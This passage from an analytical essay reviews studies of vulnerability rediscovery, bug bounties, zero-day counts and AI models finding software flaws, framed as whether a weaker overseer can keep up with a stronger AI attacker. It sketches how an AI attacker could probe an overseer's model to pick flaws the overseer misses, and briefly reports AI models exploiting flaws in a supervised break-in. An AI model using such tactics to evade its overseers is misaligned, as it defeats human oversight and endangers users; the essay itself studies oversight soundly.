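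When two or more parties independently find the same flaw, security researchers call it rediscovery, or a collision. Estimates of the rate among human searchers range from under 1% to over 20%, largely because the studies measured different things.

### A secret stock of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of the attackers' side, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private research group's data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone outside the group had since made each flaw public.

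They estimated from the 127 exploits with good enough dates that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. The group finished 71% of its exploits within a month, with a median of 22 days. An overseer who found flaws only as fast as the public did would have found nearly all of these after the group had finished the exploits.

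The most quoted result is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a private stock of flaws each year. Ablon and Bogart calculated this by imagining an owner who regularly discards flaws that have become public. The owner would lose 5.76% of the stock in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

However, the life expectancy implies a higher risk. If a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average and faces the same risk throughout, as their model assumes, the chance that it ends within any one year is

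1 − exp(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

The yearly losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than the median. The 13.5% is probably a better guide to how long one particular flaw will last, but even at that rate most flaws are still unknown to the public after a year.

Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that the study measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rival governments that find the same flaws and keep them secret too. That limitation matters less for overseers, because a flaw gets fixed only if someone who finds it tells the maker or the public, which is roughly what the study measured.

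### Duplicate reports

Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, responded to Rescorla, who had assumed that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited outside finders for 182 flaws. Using the finders' own reports and emails, Ozment confirmed that 14 of these flaws (7.7%) had each been reported independently by two or three people.

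*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a similar method on 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
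| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

OpenSSL's low rate probably reflects poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one. Herr and colleagues therefore exclude OpenSSL from their range of 10.8% to 21.9%.

The definition of a duplicate also affects the result. The first version of the study, from July 2017, included some duplicates that Google's automated testing generated and some repeat reports from the same person. Removing these in October lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. The revised version still counts two people who run the same public fuzzer as independent finders, which is reasonable here because an attacker and an overseer can both run it.

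In figures that Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues, a second finder reported 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% in the next tier and 25.8% in the one after. So an overseer may be least likely to find the same flaws as another searcher when those flaws are the most severe. The rate may be lower because these flaws are harder to find, but makers may also fix them faster, which leaves less time for a second report.

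### Why the rates differ

Public records leave out rediscoveries made after a software maker publishes a fix, because finding the flaw again no longer earns credit. Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a fix. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of recorded rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, but many later ones would not have been recorded. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chromium and Firefox, notes that slower fixes give other searchers more time to find the same flaw.

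Most of the public rates are higher than RAND's yearly figure, even though their short windows should make them lower. Differences between the searchers probably explain much of this gap. People who report to Google or Mozilla often use similar tools and may be after the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit builders look for different flaws and use different techniques, such as reading code by hand instead of running fuzzers. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

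Whether two searchers find the same flaws also depends on when they search. The study of Chromium and Firefox suggests that flaws are easier to find in development versions, and that developers fix many of the easy ones before release. The flaws left for attackers in the finished product are therefore harder to find, and a second searcher is less likely to find the same ones.

These rates measure the chance that anyone in a large crowd finds a given flaw, so they don't directly compare a weak searcher with a strong one. A lone overseer of average skill would do worse than the crowd, but an overseer with the maker's source code and a large budget could do much better.

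### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian assumed that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that an attacker has found ten flaws, five easy and five hard. The defender almost certainly knows the easy ones but has only a 1% chance of knowing each hard one. On average, the defender knows about five of the ten.

A rediscovery study would give the same result if the defender had a 50.5% chance of knowing each of the ten flaws. But the two defenders would have very different prospects if they kept searching. The table uses the same formula as Anderson's example.

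| Defender's total search time | Known, if all ten are equally hard | Known, if five are easy and five hard |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Twice as long | 75.5% | 51.0% |
| Ten times as long | 99.9% | 54.8% |

An overseer can get a better idea of which column describes its situation by checking whether further searching still turns up flaws that others have reported. An overall rate of rediscovery doesn't distinguish between the columns.

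If an attacker could tell which flaws were hard to find, it would save those for attacks, and the chance that the defender already knew the flaw used would fall from about 50% to 1%. Human attackers may struggle to tell. Ablon and Bogart found no type of flaw, platform or exploit that clearly lasted longer than the others, and flaws in open and closed source code lasted about equally long. Their sample was small. An AI attacker might have a simpler test if it could run the overseer's model, because it could see which flaws that model missed.

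### What each further flaw costs

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how much more computing power it takes to find more flaws. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two.

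If finding each additional flaw does require doubling the computing power, an attacker with R times the overseer's computing power finds only log₂ R more flaws. Eight times the power yields three more, and a thousand times yields about ten. Flaws that take the attacker little computing power to find also take the overseer little to find again. An overseer that is only slightly weaker should therefore miss very few flaws.

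How much a stronger searcher gains depends on how many flaws each doubling of effort yields. The model by Brady, Anderson and Ball also implies that each new flaw takes longer to find. If the next find after t hours of searching takes another t/k hours, the number of flaws found grows in proportion to k × ln t, and each doubling of effort adds about 0.69k flaws. At one flaw per doubling, k is about 1.4. If k were 1,000, an attacker who had searched twice as long as the overseer would have found nearly 700 more flaws. The rising effort per flaw therefore helps a weaker overseer most in software where few people can still find flaws.

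The result also assumes that both sides use the same method. Fuzzing is slow when only rare inputs trigger a flaw, but a searcher who reads the code may see the mistake without guessing such an input. If an attacker gets a new method first, a flaw that would take the overseer's fuzzers centuries to find might take the attacker an hour. More machines would barely help the overseer, which would need the new method too. Ozment observed that when someone discovers a new class of flaw, other people start looking for examples of it, and several often find the same ones.

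### What old flaws reveal

The age of flaws is another clue to how much past searchers missed. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) that flaws in open-source software last about four years on average before someone fixes them. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL.

Searching can be useful even when flaws survive for years. Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the code at the start, and it took more than two and a half years for half of those to surface. But reports of these flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that searchers were using up the supply.

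Searchers were at least using up the flaws they could find at the time. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. It did not appear in their data because nobody had reported it. A falling rate of reports can mean that few flaws remain, or only that current methods can find few of those that remain.

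The OpenBSD flaw is in code from 1998 that tracks which pieces of a network message have arrived. Carlini and colleagues describe two mistakes that were normally harmless, because the second could take effect only if a number met two apparently contradictory conditions. An extreme enough value made the computer's arithmetic go wrong, so both conditions held. A reviewer who checked either mistake alone could reasonably have dismissed it.

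Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The underlying mistake was made in 2003 and became a security flaw when the code was rewritten in 2010. FFmpeg marks unused positions in a table with a special number. A real count can reach the same number, but only in a very unusual video frame. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg intensively for years without finding the flaw, so it was hard for one method to find and easier for another.

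An old flaw isn't necessarily hard to find, since it may be in a file that nobody has examined. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), by Sandy Clark, Stefan Frei, Matt Blaze and Jonathan Smith, found that new software usually has a "honeymoon" before anyone reports its first flaw. The paper concluded that the length of this period depends mainly on how familiar searchers are with the software, and much less on the software's quality.

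That explanation seems unlikely for FFmpeg, given how much testing it received. It is harder to rule out for OpenBSD, but that flaw was not easy for Mythos Preview to find either. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on the operating system about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and the flaw was the most critical of several dozen findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The OpenBSD flaw causes a crash, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be difficult to exploit, so neither shows that attackers had missed a way to take control of machines.

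### Could smaller models have found them?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested whether finding such flaws requires a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Fort reports giving eight small or cheap models only the function that contained the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, and all eight found it. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one model worked out the whole problem. Another came close, and a third described the code as robust. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion because it builds such systems from many different models.

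Fort made the search much easier by choosing which function the models would examine. For the FreeBSD flaw, he also told them that the function handled data from the network and which value came from the incoming message. One critic writes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the models also received a description of the flaw, but Fort's own account mentions only the code and this context.

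In a follow-up test, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version and in 12 of 18 on the repaired version, so a warning was only one and a half times as likely when the flaw was present. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right every time. If one function in a thousand were flawed and the models gave warnings at these overall rates on all code, an overseer would get about 666 false warnings for each real one. The false-warning rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because repaired code looks so much like the flawed original.

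In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) made the task harder by giving models the whole file that contained the flaw. Three models had three attempts at each of six flaws.

| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, 17 years old | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, 27 years old | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, 16 years old | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
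| Two other FFmpeg flaws | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Linux | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Kimi K2, which was in both tests, found the FreeBSD flaw every time and came close to explaining the OpenBSD one when given only the relevant function, but it found neither when given the whole file. The OpenBSD file has 4,461 lines and the function with the flaw has 179, so choosing the function removes about 96% of the code. The models usually reported some other plausible mistake in the same file rather than nothing, and a separate checking step often failed to correct them.

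The tests also differed in their prompts and tools, and possibly in the version of Kimi K2, so code selection may not explain the whole difference. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list is dated May 2025, so it may be an older model. Nine failures are also weak evidence that a model cannot find a flaw. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all nine would still fail 39% of the time. By comparison, Mythos Preview had about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

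Software can automate some of the work of choosing which code to examine. AISLE's later post *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanner using small models detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, and that scanning whole codebases found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. A weaker overseer could therefore probably have found the FreeBSD flaw. The evidence is much less encouraging for the OpenBSD flaw. Some weaker models can recognise it in isolated code, but none found it when they had to search even one file.

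### When everyone uses similar models

Linux developers have seen different people find the same flaw much more often now that people use AI to search the code. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said the security mailing list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the list was also getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

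In May, Linus Torvalds blamed duplicate vulnerability reports on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports. According to the Linux kernel's new documentation, several researchers often find the same flaw on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that the documentation now requires people to publicly report flaws they find with AI. A private report offers less protection if others are likely to find the flaw that day.

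Similar tools could plausibly explain the increase in duplicate reports, but so could the larger number of reports. Ten times as many reports create about a hundred times as many pairs that could match. The developers haven't published a rate that would separate the two effects. If the tools are the main cause, an overseer with the same tools as attackers should find many of the same flaws, but perhaps no earlier.

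### One model generation apart

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) provides the best direct comparison of weaker and stronger models. Yang, Yang and colleagues collected 265 real code changes that introduced or failed to remove a security flaw in widely used software, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight AI models reviewed each change once, with access to the rest of the code but no description of the flaw. A model got credit only if it explained what was wrong.

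Two of the models, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol, were successive OpenAI versions run with the same tools and reasoning effort.

| | GPT-6 sol found it | GPT-6 sol missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 sol found it** | 144 | 4 |
| **GPT-5.6 sol missed it** | 58 | 59 |

The newer model found almost everything the older one did, while the older model found 144 (71%) of the 202 flaws that the newer one found. If their successes had been independent, they would have found only about 113 flaws in common. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026, and Yang and colleagues reported results for both models in October. An overseer about three months behind might therefore miss nearly three in ten of the flaws that a stronger searcher could find, even if someone showed it the right code changes.

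Chance accounts for some of these misses, because a model doesn't find the same flaws every time. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports on 24 test configurations, each run twice. Between 35% and 83% of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both, depending on the model. But GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found. Chance alone would not explain that difference.

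The eight models also missed many of the same flaws. If their misses were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of all eight missing even one of the 265 flaws, given each model's miss rate, but they all missed 23. The four strongest models together found 241 flaws, and the four weaker ones added one. An older test, *QuiLL* (2025), found a similar pattern, in which some flaws were detected by nearly every model and others by none. Flaws that a group of similar overseers all miss do no harm while attackers miss them too, but a stronger attacker could exploit them.

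Weaker models seem to add more in other kinds of search. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the strongest model found only 160 of the 265 confirmed flaws that the models found between them (a different set from the one Yang and colleagues used). Thirty-eight flaws were found by only one model each. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models below the frontier on 95 flaws that AI had discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes, and the ten together found 84 when they had extra context. One pass from each of the four leading models would find about 68, only slightly more than the best model found in four.

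These results may differ because Yang and colleagues pointed every model to the same code change. Models that search more widely can also differ in where they look, so a weaker one may find a flaw in code that a stronger one never examined. An overseer could therefore run several different models, but that would help less with flaws that all of them misunderstand.

A different method might catch flaws that AI agents miss. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI agents with static analysis, which checks code against rules without running it, and found that each caught problems the other missed. Snyk sells a static analysis tool and used its output as the reference list, so the comparison favours the tool. The AI agents also shared a mistake in one program, where all 25 runs reported a database flaw in a harmless imitation of database code.

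Running the same model inside a security review system can also recover some missed flaws. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a system Anthropic built, and its success rate rose by 7.7 percentage points at about ten times the cost. It attempted 22 flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary review, and found six. But each of those six reports listed more than a dozen possible problems, so someone still had to work out which one was dangerous. Even in ordinary review, 68% of misses included a warning that identified a file containing the flaw but explained the problem incorrectly. Such a warning could lead a more skilled reviewer to the flaw, but it could also lead a developer to fix the wrong thing and consider the file safe.

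## Who finds flaws first in practice?

A flaw that overseers miss does harm only if an attacker finds and uses it. Nobody keeps a full record of who found each flaw first, so researchers infer the order from the reports that software makers pay for, the attacks that investigators catch and the prices that buyers offer for secret exploits. Defenders find many more flaws than attackers are known to use. But when attackers find a flaw first, defenders can remain unaware of it for months.

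### What outsiders find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bug bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Outsiders who earned bounties found 28% of the fixed flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190.

Bug bounties found more flaws for the money than hiring would have. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one member of a browser security team cost about $500. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, and its most productive internal researcher found 263. The programme costs appear to cover only the rewards, though, and staff also have to check every report, including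 the useless ones, which matters more now than it did in 2013.

One very good employee found 71% as many flaws as the whole crowd, so the crowd's advantage may lie less in its skill than in its variety. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested that idea on 35 programmes run through HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for other organisations. They found that the number of flaws discovered in a programme, B, grows slightly faster than the number of hunters, h:

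B ∝ h^1.10

A programme with twice as many hunters therefore had about 2.1 times as many finds. But individual hunters slowed down quickly. The probability of making a kth find in the same programme fell as k^(−1.85), while the total reward for k finds grew as k^1.40. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the two to measure expected payoff, which fell as k^(−0.45). By the tenth find, it was little more than a third of its value at the first. For hunters who moved between programmes, the same measure rose slowly, as k^0.19.

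So hunters move on, and a programme's weekly finds drop to about a fifth of their initial level within a year. Maillart and colleagues read this as support for the theory of Brady, Anderson and Ball that each tester exercises a program in a slightly different way and soon finds the flaws that approach can reveal. If the theory is right, a newcomer can find flaws that better hunters missed, much as Raymond argued. A thousand copies of one AI model would presumably add much less than a thousand people, because the copies would test programs in similar ways.

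The data can't fully establish this. They record rewards, so they leave out hunters who searched and found nothing. A programme with many flaws may also attract more hunters, rather than more hunters leading to more flaws being found. Hunters may also leave a programme because another pays better, even though many flaws remain to be found in the first.

The evidence is firmer that outsiders and employees find different flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, by Soodeh Atefi and colleagues, covers 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. In Chromium, Google's staff most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allotment, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. About 79% of the outsiders' reports concerned stable versions, the ones most people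 use, compared with 50% of the staff's.

Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable versions, so in this respect the flaws that outsiders reported were more like the exploited ones than those Google's staff found. But 71% of the exploited Chromium flaws were of high severity, compared with 45% of those that outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component called XPConnect, where outsiders seldom reported flaws. Atefi and colleagues warn that these differences may not hold more generally because they are based on so few exploited flaws.

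Software makers can pay outsiders to look for flaws where attackers look. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of such flaws rose from six in the previous 18 months to 20 in the next six, a tenfold increase in the monthly rate. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced bug hunters shifted towards the better-paid targets.

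Some of the increase may have come from a separate bounty for cloud services that Google launched that October. But the speed of the change suggests that people could have found many of these flaws earlier and had lacked a reason to look. An attacker who wanted to break into those services would already have had a reason, and the bounty records can't show whether one had succeeded.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports rewards of over $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025, up more than 40% on 2024. At one invitation-only event on its cloud services, hunters filed 130 reports and earned $1.6 million. These totals depend on what Google chooses to pay as well as on what hunters find, so they are a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

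### What AI did to bug bounties

In June 2025 an AI system from the company XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's American leaderboard, which ranks bug hunters largely by the reports that bug bounty programmes accept. XBOW's staff reviewed the system's findings before submitting them. The result showed that AI could find many flaws that programmes would accept, but not that it could find the hardest ones, because the leaderboard rewards quantity.

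Many people submitted AI-generated reports of security flaws without checking them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of software, had run a bug bounty since April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty would end on 31 January.

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes what Stenberg tried first. He asked people who reported flaws to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg blames people more than AI, because they label every report critical in the hope of a reward.

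False reports take up time that developers need for real ones. If one report in 20 is genuine and each takes half a day to check, a developer spends ten working days checking reports for every real flaw. Even if an overseer finds a flaw in time, attackers could still exploit it while the report waits to be checked. Ending rewards for reports removes one reason to send them, whether they are genuine or false.

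Large companies have the same problem. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Many of the automated reports were invalid, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, and Google had already complained in March of invented and trivial bugs.

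Mozilla said in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (March 2026) that duplicate reports had increased and that some outsiders had managed to "race" its internal tools. It now reserves seven days, longer than before, for its own automated methods to find a flaw. It also requires a simple test case that reproduces the problem before it will pay.

The seven-day rule affects who gets paid but doesn't make Mozilla's tools any faster. If a bounty hunter can find a new flaw before those tools do, an attacker with the same software probably can too.

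Mozilla did much better when it had a model that few others could use. According to the post that Schneier quotes, the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 came from what it called an initial evaluation, using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By comparison, Mozilla had paid for 190 reports in the three years that Finifter and colleagues studied. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, although the advisory's few credits to Claude had suggested that many were minor.

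This is the clearest case of defenders finding a large number of flaws at once, but they had privileged access to a stronger searcher, so it provides little evidence about an overseer that is behind in capability. It also doesn't show that Mozilla found those flaws first, because an attacker who had been quietly using one would not have reported it.

### Attacks caught in use

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts zero-days, the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited before a fix was public. Google's analysts found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, higher than before 2021.

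The total could stay steady even if attack and defence both changed a lot. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browsers have become harder to attack, but also that attackers have become better at hiding. Better investigation can also raise the count. In 2025 researchers recovered more complete chains of phone exploits, some with three or more flaws, whereas in earlier years they had sometimes found only one flaw in a chain.

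The count depends heavily on where defenders can look. Business products accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, and about half of those were in security and networking products. Many devices at the edge of a company's network can't run the monitoring software that would reveal a break-in, so Charrier and colleagues believe their figure of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low.

Attackers can also reduce the maker's advantage in having the source code by stealing it. In a 2025 campaign, a group that Google links to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the group could use this material to find new flaws in the companies' products. An overseer who relies on seeing code that attackers can't has to keep it secret for as long as the product is in use.

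In another case, extortionists were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a fix was available, and there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. The victims found out when the attackers emailed their executives. Spies don't have to reveal themselves as extortionists eventually do, so the typical delay between exploitation and discovery may be longer than in the known cases.

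Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a way to measure delays that nobody had noticed at the time. They worked at the security company Symantec and used records of the programs that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. Most security products recognise a malicious file only after somebody has studied the attack, but Symantec had kept a fingerprint of each file, harmless or not, with the date it appeared.

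Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that were already public and looked up the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to them. They then searched old download records for the same files. If a file appeared in those records before the flaw became public, someone had probably used it in a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to be zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to two and a half years. (The start and disclosure dates they list for each flaw are about 360 days apart on average.) Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, which helps explain why they lasted so long.

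The true delays could be longer or shorter. The longest attack first appears in the month the records begin, so it may have started earlier. Each start date is also the date a file first appeared, and the attacker must have found the flaw some time before that. On the other hand, long attacks have many more chances to show up in such records than short ones, so the sample probably has too many long ones.

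RAND's private exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, many times longer than these attacks. The two studies measured different things, but part of the gap makes sense because each use of an exploit gives defenders a chance to notice it. After a flaw in Bilge and Dumitras's study became public, attacks on it increased between twofold and 100,000-fold. Ordinary users were therefore often in the most danger after defenders had learned of the flaw, although disclosure came too late for the few people the first attackers had targeted.

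Neither record proves that attackers found these flaws first. Bilge and Dumitras point out that it is usually impossible to tell whether the maker or the attacker found a flaw first, because makers sometimes know of a flaw and give it a low priority. Some zero-day attacks may therefore exploit flaws that the maker had found but not repaired.

### Cases with AI on either side

In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a database built into a huge number of programs. Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing a zero-day attack but couldn't tell which flaw it would use. Their colleagues used Big Sleep to find the flaw, and the fix came out before the attack.

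The attackers had found that flaw first, but Big Sleep found it before they could exploit it. The analysts' clues had narrowed its search. A weaker overseer might often succeed in the same way, by using signs of an attacker's preparations to choose where to look. But this works only if the attacker leaves clues before the attack, and an AI system that finds and exploits a flaw within hours leaves little time to act on them.

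In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's models found and exploited flaws before any defender had fixed them. This attack is more relevant to AI oversight than one by criminals or spies would be, because a developer was supposed to be supervising the models.

Both are single cases that became public because companies described them. A company has an obvious reason to announce that its AI stopped an attack, but an attacker who uses AI to find a zero-day has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the exploit may not show how the attacker found the flaw.

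### Flaws nobody attacks and attacks nobody sees

Attackers never use most flaws, so counting them overstates the danger. Atefi and colleagues could link about one in 690 Chromium reports and one in 340 Firefox reports to attacks. At the Firefox rate, attackers would have exploited about one of the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The real number could be higher, since some flaws escape attack only because someone fixes them in time, and no one can observe what would have happened without the fix.

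Counting attacks has the opposite bias, because it misses attacks that nobody detects. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's original totals of 75 zero-days for 2024 and 98 for 2023. Those totals have since risen to 78 and 100 as investigators learned of past incidents. The small size of the revisions is not very reassuring, since they include only attacks that someone eventually discovered.

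Bilge and Dumitras's results allow a rough guess at how many attacks stay hidden. Symantec's analysts had listed 31 zero-days for the same four years, and only seven of those were among the 18 that the download records revealed. If the two searches were independent, the download records would have caught the same share of all zero-days as of the analysts' list, or 7/31. The total would then be

18 × 31/7 ≈ 80

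The two lists together contain 42 different flaws, so nearly half of the total would be on neither. (The analysts' yearly figures, as the study quotes them, add up to 43 and not 31. Using 43 raises the estimate to about 110 and leaves about half of them hidden.)

The two searches were not really independent. The download records could not reveal attacks through websites and often missed malware that changes its file with each copy, while the analysts could detect both. This biases the estimate upward. But both searches would tend to miss a careful attack on a handful of targets, which biases it downward. The calculation also includes only flaws that eventually became public, because Bilge and Dumitras had to start from a list of those.

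An invented example shows how much the two biases can matter. Suppose the public record contains 10,000 flaws, and attackers are known to have used 100 of them, 50 before a fix existed and 50 afterwards. Suppose attackers also used another 50 that defenders have not discovered.

| Flaws counted | Number | Share fixed before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| All on record | 10,000 | 99.5% |
| Those with a known attack | 100 | 50% |
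| Those with any attack, known or not | 150 | 33% |

All three percentages describe the same world, but overseers look nearly perfect by the first and poor by the last. Only the last matters to someone who wants to prevent attacks, and it is the only one that nobody can observe.

### What buyers pay for secret exploits

Prices could in principle provide evidence about flaws that no defender knows of, because people buy and sell them. According to Bilge and Dumitras, a secret flaw sold for $5,000 to $250,000 in 2012. Exploits for Windows, iPhones or the main browsers could fetch more than $100,000, depending on their complexity and how long the flaw stayed undisclosed. Google was then offering prizes of up to $60,000 for exploits against Chrome.

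Brokers and software companies now both offer much more for flaws. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones and up to $3 million for Chrome. The highest offer on its 2019 list was $3 million. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $250,000 that year to researchers who demonstrated a complete attack on Chrome that escaped its sandbox. Crowdfense's top offer for Chrome was 12 times that reward.

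Brokers and makers pay for somewhat different things. A broker's customers need an exploit that works reliably on real targets and stays secret, while a maker will fix the flaw as soon as it has the report. A maker also doesn't need to match a broker's price, because many researchers would refuse to sell to a broker at any price. The maximum prices that brokers advertise are partly promotional, and what they actually pay, and how often, is private.

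Still, brokers would be unlikely to offer millions for exploits that were easy to make. Rising prices are consistent with well-defended products having become harder to exploit, but growing demand could also raise prices even if exploits were no harder to build. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state spies, for the first time, and those companies sell to a growing number of customers.

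Defenders changed what they pay for reports of flaws in 2026. Curl stopped paying altogether, Google paused part of one programme, and Mozilla restricted its highest reward to attacks that take over a process outside the sandbox. These changes are consistent with a glut of easily found flaws and bad reports. They don't imply that a complete, reliable exploit has become cheap, and Mozilla kept offering its largest rewards for the flaws that such an exploit needs.

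If the price of secret exploits fell after the models of spring 2026, that could be good or bad news for overseers. Prices would fall if AI helped attackers produce exploits more cheaply, but also if it helped defenders find flaws sooner, because buyers will pay less for an exploit that they expect to stop working sooner. Someone who values access to a target at $500,000 a year might pay up to $3.45 million for an exploit with RAND's average life of 6.9 years, but only $500,000 for one that defenders will probably discover within a year. Distinguishing the two causes would require knowing how long secret exploits now survive, and RAND could make its estimate only because a private group let it see the records.

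## Does a fix arrive before the exploit?

WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, got into Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. The fix worked, but many owners hadn't installed it, and no overseer could have protected those machines just by finding the flaw sooner. This delay is part of T in the inequality, the time it takes to report a flaw, fix it and install the fix. Organisations commonly take weeks or months to install a fix, while AI models can now turn some published fixes into exploits within hours.

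### What Mandiant's average measures

The best-known figures on time to exploit come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The table shows the series xm4ch1ne compiled in *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026). The latest value also appears in Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report.

| Flaws disclosed in | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
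| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

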